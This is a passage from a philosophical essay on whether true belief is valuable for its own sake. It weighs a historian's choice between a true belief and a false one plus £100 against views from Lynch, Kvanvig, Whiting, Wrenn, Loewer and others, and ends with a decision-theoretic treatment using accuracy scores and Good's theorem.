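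Lynch has another argument that does not involve a demon. If truth were only useful, he says, there would be nothing wrong with believing a trivial falsehood, such as that 100 gazillion trillion is the highest number. Yet, as the philosopher Bernard Williams observed, a proposition's being false is a decisive objection to believing it. Belief certainly works this way from the inside, since anyone who accepts that a claim is false has already stopped believing it. But that may be a fact about what belief is rather than about what is worth having. It also doesn't protect the historian, who will wake up under F unaware that there is anything to object to.

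### Kvanvig's empirically adequate beliefs

Jonathan Kvanvig's *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) gives an example, which Whiting also discusses, that does not require a counterfeit world. Suppose a person's beliefs are all empirically adequate, so that no prediction she bases on them ever fails. They are then as useful to her as true beliefs would be. Kvanvig says she would still feel duped if she learned that they were untrue. Since she has lost nothing useful, he takes her reaction to show that she valued truth for more than its usefulness.

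"Duped" suggests that somebody has tricked her, and people resent tricks even when they do no harm, so a case without a trickster is better. Suppose a physicist learns that there are no electrons, although every prediction based on electrons will still come true. She may well be dismayed, because she spent her career trying to find out what matter is made of. An electrician who hears the same news may not care. If the physicist's dismay shows that she valued truth for its own sake, the electrician's indifference should count as evidence too. Together, their reactions suggest that people value truth about some subjects and not others, which does not show that true belief is good in general.

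Whiting's own reply to both Lynch and Kvanvig is that such reactions show only that people think false belief is bad, which is different from thinking that true belief is good. The distinction doesn't affect the historian's choice, because she will have a definite belief whichever option she takes. She should choose T whether she wants to be right or only wants not to be wrong.

### The objection from imagined discovery

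Kvanvig's example has a more obvious weakness: the person in it finds out. The historian and the people in Lynch's demon world never will. A critic can therefore say that the discomfort these cases produce is misplaced. Someone who thinks about undetected error pictures the moment of detection, feels some of what she would feel then, and takes the feeling as a reason to avoid the error. But the case rules out that moment, so she should ignore the feeling.

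This point has some merit, because in ordinary life nobody can promise that a mistake will never come to light, and people may not fully believe the promise even in a story. Nozick asks readers who say they would plug in to the experience machine to check whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they then talked themselves out of it because they thought only experience could matter. He is right to warn against letting a theory decide the case in advance. But when people react on first impulse, they are least likely to have taken in the guarantee that error will never show.

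Still, the objection usually gets the order of explanation wrong. Suppose a man leaves his dog at a kennel, collects it in good health, and later learns that the staff kicked it. The news upsets him because he wanted them to treat the dog well. If he had only wanted to avoid upsetting news, the kennel could have satisfied him by keeping the kicking secret. In the same way, the physicist would not be dismayed to discover that her beliefs are false unless she already cared about something that the discovery shows she lacked. That need not be truth, as she might be worried about looking foolish to her colleagues, but her dismay has to come from some concern that she had before the discovery.

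This suggests a test of what someone minds. If they mind only being found out, or finding out, then a guarantee against discovery should remove their worry. It would not reassure the parents in Nozick's example, who know from the start that their child will never detect the deception and find the life unappealing partly for that reason. The historian can apply the same test to herself. She knows that F carries no risk of discovery, so if discovery were her only concern, she should take the £100 without hesitation. If she believes the guarantee and still prefers T, she is objecting to the error itself.

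The critic might then say that the historian wants to avoid the unease she would feel after choosing F, in the minutes before the anaesthetic. Nozick answers a similar suggestion about the moments before someone plugs into his machine by saying that a few moments of distress are nothing next to a lifetime of bliss, and by asking why anyone would feel distress at all if plugging in is the best decision. Avoiding the unease may well be worth less than £100 to the historian, and if so it cannot explain why she gives up the money. The unease also needs explaining. She can feel it without imagining a future discovery, because she already knows what F would do to her belief.

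This reply defends the historian's account of what she wants. It does not show that what she wants is good.

### Truth as part of a larger good

The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard defends the value of true belief by connecting it to authenticity, whose value is harder to deny. In *What is this Thing Called Knowledge?* (2010), which Whiting quotes, he says that people want an authentic life, one in touch with the world, in which their relationships are genuine and their achievements real, and that they value truth because they value authenticity. The argument is that authenticity is good for its own sake, and that true belief is part of an authentic life rather than a means to it, so true belief is good for its own sake too.

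Whiting grants that authenticity is good and that it requires true belief, but he denies that this makes true belief good wherever it occurs. He imagines a man called René, for whom a demon tosses a coin whenever he is about to form a belief. The demon gives him a true belief for heads and a false one for tails. So far the coin has always landed heads, so everything René believes is true, yet he is hardly in touch with the world. Whiting compares him to an archer whose arrow is blown off course by one gust of wind and back on course by another. The arrow hits the target, but the hit isn't much of an achievement. If true belief is valuable only as part of an authentic life, then René's true beliefs lack that value.

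The historian is better off than René, because T does not leave the answer to chance. But she does not work out the answer either, and it is unclear how much authenticity one correct name adds to her life. Pritchard's argument is more persuasive about beliefs that a person's life is built on, such as the deceived artist's belief that his family loves him.

McGrath identifies a general fault in arguments of this kind while discussing a similar one by Lynch. Lynch argues that intellectual integrity is good for its own sake or is part of something that is, such as happiness. He infers that because caring about truth for its own sake is part of integrity, it is also good for its own sake, and therefore so is truth. McGrath replies that the parts of a good thing need not be good elsewhere. In a stock example he uses, it is good for its own sake to give a failing grade to someone who has done failing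 work. Giving a failing grade is part of that, but there is nothing good about giving one unfairly. So a true belief may be good as part of a life of integrity without being good in other lives.

McGrath also questions the inference from the value of caring about something to the value of the thing itself. It may be good for its own sake to care about the beauty of one's garden, even if that beauty isn't good for its own sake. Suppose the historian chooses T, but a nurse mixes up the two procedures and she wakes up with the wrong name. Her choice showed just as much integrity as if the operation had gone to plan. So integrity may be a reason for her to choose T, but it does not make the resulting belief good.

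A further puzzle is why integrity should involve caring about truth and not about falsehood. Bertrand Russell worried in 1904 that if some propositions are simply true and others false, as some roses are red and others white, then the preference for truth looks like "a mere unaccountable prejudice". McGrath answers that the proposition that p is true if and only if p, so someone who cares about truth has to attend to whether p and ignore what she would like to be the case. His example is a member of a hiring committee who dislikes a candidate's politics. If the member has integrity, he will not let this affect his view of whether she is serious about the job, and he will challenge a colleague who dismisses her on a hunch. Caring about falsehood would not lead him to do these things.

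Minimalists put this feature of truth at the centre of their theory, and McGrath thinks it allows them to explain why truth is preferable. One minimalist, auf der Straße, concludes that truth as such has no value because it is not a genuine property. In his example, a person wants to be immortal and believes correctly that green pills will make her so. She succeeds because the pills work, and he thinks her success can be explained without mentioning truth. He allows that particular true beliefs are valuable when they help people succeed. The historian's belief will not help her do anything, so on his view it has no value of that kind. But his explanation is about success, and McGrath describes a concern that a person can have whether or not it brings her success.

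Even where Pritchard's argument works, it makes the value of truth depend on the value of authenticity. Truth can still have final value if "final" means non-instrumental, but not on the stricter account Tucker distinguishes, on which final value does not derive from any other value.

### Yudkowsky on what one wants

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* mostly avoids inferring what is good from what people prefer. Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said, to Stock's apparent surprise, that he would therefore make sure never to take them. Neither man doubted that the pills would feel better, but Yudkowsky wanted to make discoveries as well as enjoy them.

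He does not deny that happiness matters, or that people tend to do what makes them happy. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, one result is less pain, but it doesn't follow that relieving the pain was his only reason, or even his main one. Reducing all value to happiness requires showing that happiness is the only result that ever counts, which is much harder than showing that it is usually one of the results that count.

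He also does not go to the other extreme and value things unrelated to anyone's experience. He says he would not value a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a room where no one ever sees them. For full value he seems to require both a fact and a person's response to it, so a scientific discovery has to be genuine and somebody has to take joy in it. By this standard T offers the historian more than F does. She is satisfied under either option that she knows who wrote the letter, but only under T is she right, which makes her satisfaction a response to a fact.

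Yudkowsky would not enter a holodeck, the simulated environment in *Star Trek*, even if he could take a pill afterwards to erase the memory. "I'm not just concerned with my own awareness of the uncomfortable fact", he writes. He would be disturbed if other people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out. Like Nozick's machine, the holodeck involves both error and the loss of real company, and Yudkowsky also cares whether people achieve happiness by their own efforts. His list of things he values for their own sake includes science but does not name truth.

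Yudkowsky is reporting what he wants, so he does not need his preference to be evidence of a value that exists independently of it, and Wrenn's doubt about such evidence does not affect him. The historian could likewise say that she wants to be right about the letter, without claiming that everyone should. But her opponents can use the same defence. If Stock wants the joy of discovery and does not mind whether he has discovered anything, Yudkowsky can decline to join him but has given him no reason to refuse the pills.

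## The view that what we value is not truth as such

Several philosophers accept that a person can prefer a true belief to an undetectably false one, but deny that truth gives the belief its value, or much of it. They usually begin with truths that nobody seems to have any reason to believe.

### Trivial truths and omniscience

Nobody wants to find out whether the number of blades of grass in Wrenn's back yard is prime, and Wrenn doesn't think this is a mistake. He borrows Kvanvig's word "pointless" for such truths, meaning that believing them has no value beyond whatever value true belief has as such. A telephone directory is full of them. Stephen Grimm, in a passage that Whiting quotes, imagines declining to spend an evening memorising the directory for Topeka, Kansas, and doubts that he has missed a chance to enrich himself, even intellectually. If every true belief were good for its own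 sake, he would have missed thousands of small goods.

Kvanvig and Lynch reply that trivial truths are worth having but rarely worth the effort of learning, because people have limited time and memory. To remove such limits, Kvanvig imagines a being with unlimited powers and no unmet needs. He says the ideal for such a being would include omniscience, and an omniscient being knows the Topeka directory by heart. Wrenn compares a being that believes every truth with one that believes every important truth but no pointless ones. He agrees that the first seems better, although its only advantage is that it believes the pointless truths too. Kvanvig adds that people do pursue some apparently useless truths, as when they explore the universe just to find out what is there, and he thinks only the final value of truth could justify this.

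Whiting doubts that we can learn much about the value of single beliefs from omniscience. It may be ideal to believe all truths without each true belief being good by itself, much as a collector may prize a complete set of stamps that includes some worthless ones. An omniscient being also knows things, so people may be admiring its knowledge. And on many traditional conceptions God created and sustains the universe, so perhaps no fact is trivial to God, even if many are trivial to us. Whiting also sees nothing good in a person's forming a true belief about the length and colour of one of his hairs, even if he has nothing else to do and can form it effortlessly.

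*Why can't what is true be valuable?* calls omniscience a dubious ideal, but points out that if omniscience is an ideal, people's sense that trivial truths are worthless must be unreliable. The paper, which is about whether truths themselves have value, also compares truth with smoking. Smoking can explain why one person has cancer even though many smokers never get it. Similarly, a belief's truth might help explain why it is valuable, even if some other true beliefs are worthless.

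Some defenders of truth make a narrower claim. Pritchard, in *Veritic Desire*, argues that a lover of truth wants to understand the fundamental nature of reality, not to collect as many true beliefs as possible. This explains why such a person can ignore the directory, but it doesn't help the historian much, since the authorship of one letter is hardly fundamental. A claim that auf der Straße considers helps her more. His keys lie to the right of a candle on his desk, and most people have no reason to hold any belief about that, but one might say that anyone who does hold one should have the right one. The historian will wake up with a belief about the letter either way, so this claim is all she needs. He objects that falsehoods are often useful, so the claim needs an "other things being equal" clause, and nobody has spelled one out. The historian's case partly does so, because her life under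 T and her life under F will differ only in the truth of her belief and £100.

### What a pointless truth is worth

Suppose that the fully omniscient being really is better off. Wrenn replies that this shows only that truth is worth having when it is free, which he calls "the merest quantum of value". To find out whether truth is worth any more than that, he asks what people ought to give up for it:

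1. If truth were better in itself than some other good, there would be a price that people ought to be willing to pay for some amount of pointless truth. Anyone who refused to pay it would be undervaluing truth.
2. There is no such price. For example, someone who won't put up with even a short headache to learn the ratio of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, to Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas, is not making a mistake.
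3. So truth is not better in itself than anything else that is good in itself.

Wrenn asks whether people should make sacrifices for pointless truths, because nobody could be making those sacrifices for some other benefit. He thinks other goods pass this test. For example, he thinks a person who would not give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* is making a mistake about beauty.

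Wrenn argues that some comparisons between truth and other goods are easy. Everyone should choose ending starvation over learning the ratio of Smiths to Joneses. Everyone should also refuse a genie's offer to count the grass if it meant destroying every trace of the *Mona Lisa*. These cases answer a possible objection that truth is too different from pleasure and beauty to be compared with them, and that the lack of a rate for trading them against truth therefore shows nothing.

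As part of the same argument, Wrenn imagines someone choosing between two oracles and then forgetting them. He uses the case to test whether truth is at least better than other intellectual goods, such as justification. Oracle A is more reliable by a tenth of a percentage point, but only Oracle B gives persuasive reasons. Wrenn thinks it is no mistake to choose Oracle B, so truth is not always worth more than justification. But if Oracle A were right 99% of the time and Oracle B only 1%, choosing B for its arguments would look like a mistake to many people, even on unimportant matters. If they are right, either truth is better than some amount of another good, or justification isn't good in itself.

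Wrenn also argues that truth probably has no value of its own. If each pointless truth were worth something, enough of them would be worth a ten-minute headache. He thinks that no number is, not even a billion, and that the best explanation is that each one is worth nothing. He mentions another explanation, that each new truth is worth less than the one before, so that the total never passes a certain limit, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1. He sets this aside because a thing's intrinsic value should not depend on its relation to other things, including how many true beliefs a person already has. This is a good reason if "intrinsic" is meant strictly. But the truth of a belief is already a relation between the belief and the world, so people who claim only final value for truth can accept that its value diminishes.

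The argument also depends on readers sharing Wrenn's judgement that no price is ever required. The philosopher Justin Fisher suggested to him that it would be a mistake to prefer a 99% chance of a free pointless truth to a 100% chance of one. If Fisher is right, truth is worth something, though perhaps very little.

Wrenn thinks that when people pay for useless truths, the value they get is usually satisfaction. An unanswered question can annoy someone as much as hearing "shave and a haircut" without its "two bits", and it can be reasonable to pay to end that annoyance. But F would end the historian's annoyance just as well as T. If she pays £100 for T, she is paying for truth alone, which Wrenn thinks is probably worth nothing in itself.

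Even so, Wrenn doesn't call her unreasonable. He says that people can rationally care enough about truth to make some sacrifices for it, and that those who do are not overvaluing it. This is hard to square with his bolder thesis, that the tiniest bit of any other good is worth more than any amount of truth alone. He also says that preferring the worse to the better is a mistake, which together with the bolder thesis seems to imply that it is a mistake to give up a small pleasure for a pointless truth. Wrenn could avoid this by keeping only his more modest thesis, that truth is never better than other goods, and allowing that when little is at stake neither may be better. Or he could say that what people care about need not match what is valuable, which he is inclined to think anyway.

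### Why people would care anyway

Anyone who denies that truth has value of its own needs to explain why so many people care about it as if it did. One of Wrenn's three explanations is that caring about truth is good for people. Research that looks pointless sometimes produces useful inventions, many people enjoy finding things out, and psychologists have linked traits such as love of learning with satisfaction in life.

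Another explanation is that people learn to like whatever regularly accompanies something they already like, which is why advertisers surround their products with pleasant pictures. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson suggest that people similarly value good motives at first because they lead to good actions, then go on valuing them even when no good action follows. Wrenn extends this to truth. People tend to credit their successes to their own skill and knowledge but blame their failures on circumstances, so they notice true belief mostly when things go well. He admits that this part is conjecture.

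His last explanation compares believing with playing chess. Checkmate isn't good in itself, but anyone playing chess has to treat it as a goal. If belief by its nature aims at truth, as some philosophers hold, then people will see truth as good whenever they think of themselves as believers. This may explain why nobody can knowingly settle for a false belief. It explains less about the historian, who is choosing beforehand which belief to have, a bit like someone choosing which game to play.

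In a later book, *The True and the Good* (2023), he goes further and argues that people ought to care about truth. According to Timothy Perrine's review, the argument is that a trait is a moral virtue if it promotes more good overall than its opposite does, and truthfulness promotes trust and intellectual integrity, among other things. Truthful people want true beliefs, so people ought to want true beliefs, and in that sense true beliefs are valuable. Perrine objects to the last step, using Roger Crisp's example of a demon who will torment you unless you desire a saucer of mud. You would have an excellent reason to desire the mud even though it is worthless.

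Perrine's objection does not affect the rest of the argument, which may be enough for the historian. She could say that her choice comes from a trait that does a great deal of good, though it does none this time. That would help explain how a reasonable person could pay £100 to be right about the letter, but it would not show that being right is worth that much.

### False belief as bad, true belief as merely not bad

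Whiting agrees that trivial truths are worthless but thinks false beliefs are bad whatever they are about. He contrasts two principles:

- **Truth is good:** it is good to believe that p if and only if p is true.
- **Falsehood is bad:** it is bad to believe that p if and only if p is false.

He rejects the first because it makes every true belief good, and accepts the second. On his view, a true belief is, as such, merely not bad. Someone who would be embarrassed to lose a marathon may be just as embarrassed by the attention of winning, and would rather finish in the middle or not run at all. Likewise, a person who hates error need not want more true beliefs, and might be content with fewer beliefs. Error, like other bad things, can also have benefits that outweigh its badness. For example, a job applicant who wrongly thinks he is likely to succeed may get the job because of his confidence.

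Whiting uses the cases that Lynch and Kvanvig offer in defence of truth to support his own view. Readers who refuse to live in the demon's world, or who would feel duped by successful but untrue beliefs, can mind error without thinking that each extra truth would improve their lives. And if the falsity of a claim is a decisive objection to believing it, as Williams said, then Whiting's principle explains this better than Lynch's, which implies only that a false belief is not good. Whiting draws the same conclusion from Pritchard's argument about authenticity, since false beliefs are arguably enough to make a life inauthentic.

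Whiting also offers a new test. Suppose you can either hold two beliefs, one true and one false, or hold neither. He thinks it is clearly better to hold neither, so the true belief does not make up for the false one. This supports an asymmetry, but perhaps a smaller one than he wants. The test can't show that true belief is worth nothing, because holding neither would still be better if a true belief were worth 1 and a false one −3.

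Whiting has his own problem with trivia. Suppose he believes that he has 100,046 hairs on his head when he has 100,047. Many people would say that this error does not matter. Whiting replies that you would turn down an offer to fill your head with trivial truths but accept an offer to rid it of trivial falsehoods. He admits that this is not an argument, and relies on the cases above. Wrenn's question about how much we should endure for accuracy is a problem for him too, since it is hard to believe that anyone ought to endure a headache to correct the count by one hair. If that shows that trivial truths are worthless, it also seems to show that trivial errors are harmless.

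Whiting gives the historian more support than Wrenn does, because he counts an undetected error as bad in itself. But suppose the surgeon adds a third option, N, under which she wakes up with no opinion about the letter. Whiting's principle gives her a reason to prefer both N and T to F, but not to prefer T to N. Since she badly wants to know who wrote the letter, she would presumably also pay something to have T instead of N. Whiting explains why she might pay to avoid being wrong, but not why she would pay for T over N.

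### Stich's doubt and Loewer's reply

Stephen Stich goes further than either of them in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Loewer (1993) quotes him in *The Value of Truth* as claiming that once people see the matter clearly, most "will not find any value" in having true beliefs, even as a means to other things. Loewer finds this astonishing and discusses three considerations behind it.

Stich first argues that true beliefs can do harm. Harry's flight leaves at eight and is going to crash, but he thinks it leaves at nine, so he misses it and lives. Second, Stich argues that there are countless alternatives to truth. A belief is true if things are as it represents them, which depends on what its terms refer to. But one could invent another relation, reference\*, on which "Socrates" refers\* to Aristotle, and define truth\* accordingly. Stich asks why people should want true beliefs when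 they could have true\* ones. Finally, he thinks that the reference of our terms depends on a complicated set of causal links, which philosophers pick out by consulting intuitions that could have been different with different training. He sees no reason why anyone should care about that set of links in particular.

Loewer answers with a result from decision theory. Suppose an agent thinks that a claim S is 60% likely to be true. One action pays her 10 if S is true and nothing if it is false, and another pays 8 if S is false and nothing if it is true. If she acts at once, she should choose the first action, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she can find out beforehand whether S is true, she will always choose the action that pays, and can expect

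0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2.

If she instead acquires whichever belief is false, she will always choose the wrong action and get nothing. So before she investigates, she should prefer the policy of believing the truth. Loewer has to suppose that she then forgets which policy she chose, because she could not hold a belief while recognising that it was false. The historian also forgets her choice.

Loewer treats Harry's true belief as a gamble that usually turns out well. Before anyone knows about the crash, Harry thinks the chance of a crash is only 2%. On Loewer's figures, a policy of believing the truth about the departure time has an expected value of 10.4 for Harry, compared with about 9 for believing the opposite. The true belief turns out badly for him, but that doesn't make the policy bad, just as losing a bet doesn't show that it was foolish to take it. As for the causal links, Loewer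 points out that money also depends on people's attitudes and is not a natural kind, yet nobody concludes that it is worthless.

This argument is a convincing defence of truth as a means, but Loewer says it covers only beliefs that bear on the agent's decisions. The historian's belief will not bear on any. Loewer also notes that if someone paid the agent 10 to adopt the policy of false belief, she should accept, because 10 is more than 9.2. For the historian the corresponding figure is zero, so by this reasoning £100 is more than enough. Loewer also believes that truth has intrinsic value, but he mostly leaves that aside.

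But the historian can answer Stich's question about truth\*. On a version of reference\* in which "the minister" refers\* to the secretary and "the secretary" to the minister, F would give her a true\* belief. But she wants to be right about a particular man who held a particular pen, and reinterpreting her words would not give her that. Her preference for T is therefore not an arbitrary loyalty to one relation between words and things. Stich predicts that most people will lose such a preference once they think clearly, but he does not say it is unintelligible, and the historian may be one of those who keep it.

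### Truth and the projects it serves

Jane Heal has a less drastic explanation of why truth seems important. Piller, in *Desiring the Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, quotes her view that truth is transparent, in that it lets whatever is valuable in a project "shine through" but adds no value itself. On her view, true beliefs matter because people need them for worthwhile projects. She compares pursuing a match between beliefs and facts apart from any such project to trying to provide a gnome for every garden and a garden for every gnome.

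Piller agrees that what we value is not truth as such. He thinks people want to act well and need an accurate picture of their situation to do so. He doesn't think we can show that truth as such matters to us by saying that a belief is correct only if it is true. The correct place for a right shoe is the right foot, but a father who wears it on the left to amuse his children has done nothing wrong. Piller knows nobody in Irkutsk and has no interest in its telephone directory, yet he still thinks of himself as interested in truth, because he wants correct answers to the questions that concern him.

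He also separates an interest in truth from a wish to be right. Lynch says that nobody likes to be wrong, but people who expect war in the Middle East usually hope that they are. Piller imagines a patient waiting for the result of a test for a serious illness. She would rather be healthy than ill, and whichever she is, she wants to believe it. Her order of preference is:

1. healthy, and believing that she is healthy;
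2. healthy, but believing that she is ill;
3. ill, and believing that she is ill;
4. ill, but believing that she is healthy.

The patient in Piller's example would rather be healthy and mistaken than ill and right, so she does not want the world to confirm her beliefs. But if she is ill, she would rather believe that she is ill than believe that she is healthy, although the false belief would be more comfortable. This shows her interest in truth. According to Piller, a patient who would prefer the comfortable false belief has given up her concern for truth, though he does not say that she is unreasonable.

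On this account the historian is interested in truth, because she does not mind whether the minister or the secretary wrote the letter and wants only to believe whichever is true. It is harder to say whether Piller and Heal would think T worth having. The historian will never act on her belief, so its truth will not help her to act well. But Heal emphasises that a true belief can contribute to a worthwhile project without being merely a means to it. The historian spent years trying to identify the letter's author, and if that project was worthwhile, being right might be part of its success. However, the surgeon would supply the answer. If the historian's project was to work it out from the evidence, the project ended when she entered the hospital, and T cannot complete it.

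### The value of justified false belief

Veritists usually say that justification is valuable because it tends to lead to truth. In *Epistemic Value and the New Evil Demon*, Madison argues that justification is also good for its own sake. He imagines two victims of an evil demon who makes their beliefs about the world around them false. One weighs evidence carefully and the other jumps to conclusions. Madison judges that the careful victim's beliefs are justified and intellectually better than the careless one's, although justification brings neither victim closer to the truth.

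The obvious reply is that careful reasoning is still the sort of thing that leads to truth, because it does so in the actual world. Ernest Sosa uses a similar idea to explain why the beliefs of the demon's victims seem justified. Madison answers that a thing is valuable as a means only where it works. An Australian $20 note is worth nothing in Bolivia if nobody there will exchange it, and penicillin would lose its value as a medicine if all bacteria became resistant. One might keep the note for a possible trip to Australia, but the demon will never let his victims' reasoning succeed. Madison concludes that if their justified beliefs are still valuable, justification must have final value.

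The weak point is the judgement that these beliefs are still valuable. Madison says that anyone who rejects it needs an independent reason, and Goldman and Olsson's suggestion about good motives may provide one. They offered it partly to explain why justified false beliefs seem good in some way even if truth is the only fundamental intellectual good. If people are used to valuing careful reasoning for its results, they will probably still admire it in a world where it produces none. Wrenn uses the same suggestion against the value of truth, so anyone who accepts it in one case should at least take it seriously in the other.

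Even if Madison is right, he has not given the historian a reason to choose F. He assumes that true belief is valuable too, and denies only that it is the sole intellectual good. Her belief would be equally justified under either option, so the value of justification gives her no reason to prefer one. That would change if the surgeon made F include a clear memory of a careful argument for the wrong name, while T left her with the right name and no idea why she believed it. Madison would then have to count something in favour of F, and Wrenn, judging by what he says about the oracles, would not call either choice a mistake.

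## Whether accuracy can be a term in a utility function

We can ask whether the historian's preference is consistent without settling what a true belief is worth, which Wrenn, Whiting and Madison disagree about. Decision theorists test consistency by looking for a utility function that fits a person's preferences. A utility function can easily include a term for the accuracy of a belief, even if the believer will never learn how accurate it is. It is harder to show that someone with this utility function would behave sensibly in other situations, such as when she decides which evidence to collect.

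### What utility functions range over

Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in connection with pleasure and pain, and the word still suggests a feeling. Modern decision theorists use it only for the numbers that represent an agent's preferences, so an outcome can have high utility for someone who feels nothing special when it happens and doesn't even know that it has happened.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences among lotteries, which give prizes with known probabilities, if those preferences satisfy a few axioms. The usual modern version has four axioms. The agent can rank any two lotteries. Her rankings are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If she ranks B between A and C, she is indifferent between B and some gamble on A and C. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A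 and C to a coin toss between B and C. These axioms don't restrict what the prizes are or require the agent to learn which prize she won.

Leonard Savage's theory, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises, does not assume known probabilities. Savage begins with states, which are the ways the world might be that the agent is unsure of and can't control, and outcomes, which are what she ultimately cares about. Torsell's examples are whether it will rain this afternoon and whether she gets wet on her walk. An act assigns an outcome to every state. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, she chooses as though she had both a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. The historian's acts look like this:

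| | The minister wrote the letter | The secretary wrote the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | She believes it was the minister and is right | She believes it was the secretary and is right |
| **F** | She believes it was the secretary, is wrong, and has £100 | She believes it was the minister, is wrong, and has £100 |

Savage's theory is awkward here because his acts include every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. If one outcome is "she believes it was the minister, and it was", then some act has to produce that outcome even in the state where the secretary wrote the letter, which is impossible. One can avoid this by describing the outcomes simply as being right or being wrong, since she can be right or wrong in either state.

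Richard Jeffrey's theory, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), avoids the difficulty. It attaches both probabilities and utilities to propositions, instead of dividing decision problems into acts, states and outcomes. A proposition's utility is the average utility of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. Since "she believes p and p is true" is a proposition, an agent can prefer it to "she believes p and p is false", just as she can prefer rain to sunshine, even if she can never tell which of them holds.

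John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a philosophical view that fits naturally with these theories. A Humean, named after David Hume, thinks that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, for example when they violate transitivity, or when someone prefers one means to another even though she likes its result less and has no other reason to prefer it. A moderate Humean would not call the historian irrational so far, but would want to know what else she prefers.

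### Putting a price on accuracy

To answer that, the historian needs a formula. Let c be her credence in a claim, and let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then one way to measure accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − (c − t)².

The squared gap is the Brier score for a single claim, named after a meteorologist who used it to grade weather forecasts. The historian's utility, in pounds, might be

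utility = money gained + 200 × accuracy.

The £200 is an invented figure. It means she would pay up to £200 to be certain of the right answer instead of certain of the wrong one.

Suppose again that she wakes up 90% sure of whichever name the surgeon gives her. Her accuracy is then

T: 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99  
F: 1 − (0.9 − 0)² = 0.19.

The difference of 0.80 is worth £160 to her, which is more than £100, so she should take T. With the money included, T has a utility of 198 and F has a utility of 138. These totals are the same whoever wrote the letter, so she can choose without an opinion about who wrote it. If accuracy were worth £125 per unit to her, she would be indifferent, because 0.80 × 125 = 100. If it were worth less, she should take the money.

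Her choice also depends on how sure she will be. If she wakes up with credence c in the name she is given, her accuracy is higher under T than under F by c² − (1 − c)² = 2c − 1. At 60% confidence the difference is only 0.2, which is worth £40 at £200 per unit of accuracy, so she should take F. At that rate, T is the better choice only if she will be more than 75% sure. This seems reasonable, because a hesitant mistake leaves her closer to the truth than a confident one.

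After the operation she can no longer work out her own accuracy. She is 90% sure of a name, so she expects an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.91, whichever option she took. Her actual accuracy is 0.99 or 0.19. If she also counts the £100, which is in her account although she can't trace it, the totals are as follows:

| | T | F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy she expects on waking | 0.91 | 0.91 |
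| Her actual accuracy | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Utility she expects on waking | 182 | 282 |
| Her actual utility | 198 | 138 |

So F would leave her thinking she had done better, while T would actually satisfy her preferences better. The difference comes from a change in her information. Before the operation, she knows which option will give her a true belief about the author, and her expected utilities are 198 for T and 138 for F. Afterwards she no longer knows this. Her preferences are the same at both times, so they are not inconsistent.

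The lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern connect these numbers to choices. Suppose the surgeon offers the historian a gamble between the best combination, the right name and £100 (utility 298), and the worst, the wrong name and no money (utility 38). She should be indifferent between T and a gamble with an 8 in 13 chance of the best, because 38 + 260 × 8/13 = 198. If she needs better odds than that to accept the gamble, accuracy is worth more than £200 per unit to her. She makes this choice before the operation and never needs to learn the gamble's outcome.

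### How the term directs inquiry

The same utility function also applies when nobody can hand her the answer. Suppose that the fire has destroyed the other papers and that she thinks the minister and the secretary equally likely to have written the letter. Her credence of 0.5 carries a penalty (the squared gap) of 0.25 whoever wrote it. She can pay for a handwriting test that names the right author 80% of the time. Afterwards she will be 80% sure of the name it gives, so her expected penalty will be

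0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

The test cuts the expected penalty by 0.09, so she should be willing to pay up to £18 for it. A cheaper test that is right 70% of the time would leave an expected penalty of 0.21 and be worth £8. She therefore has a reason to pay up to £10 more for the better test, although she will never learn whether it gave her the right name. If nothing she did could affect her chance of being right, as with Descartes's evil genius, the accuracy term would add the same expected amount to each option and could not influence her choice.

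The squared penalty has a further property, strict propriety. A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone who holds a credence expects it to score better than any other credence would. If someone's credence is p, her expected penalty for holding credence x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (x − p)² is zero only when x equals p, so she expects to do worse if she moves her credence away from p without new evidence.

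The unsquared gap between credence and truth is not strictly proper. Someone who is 70% sure expects a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. She would expect a pill that made her certain to reduce the gap to 0.3, so at £200 per unit she should pay up to £24 for it. With the squared penalty, the pill would raise her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30, and she should pay up to £18 to avoid it. When the historian is 90% sure, both formulas make T better than F by 0.80, so her choice between T and F doesn't reveal which formula fits her, but her attitude to the pill would.

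Decision theorists have an older argument for collecting evidence that does not mention accuracy. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all her evidence to one based on part of it, if each is correct relative to the evidence it uses. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967 with a theorem whose proof Torsell sketches. Suppose an agent has to choose an action and can first make an observation that costs nothing. If she doesn't look, she has to pick one action for all cases. If she does look, she can pick the best action for each result, and she is still free to do the same thing whatever she sees. So she can't expect to lose by looking. Write f(j, k) for the payoff she expects from action j if the result is k, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

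Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is her expected payoff if she looks, and the right side is her expected payoff if she doesn't. They are equal only if some single action is among the best after every result.

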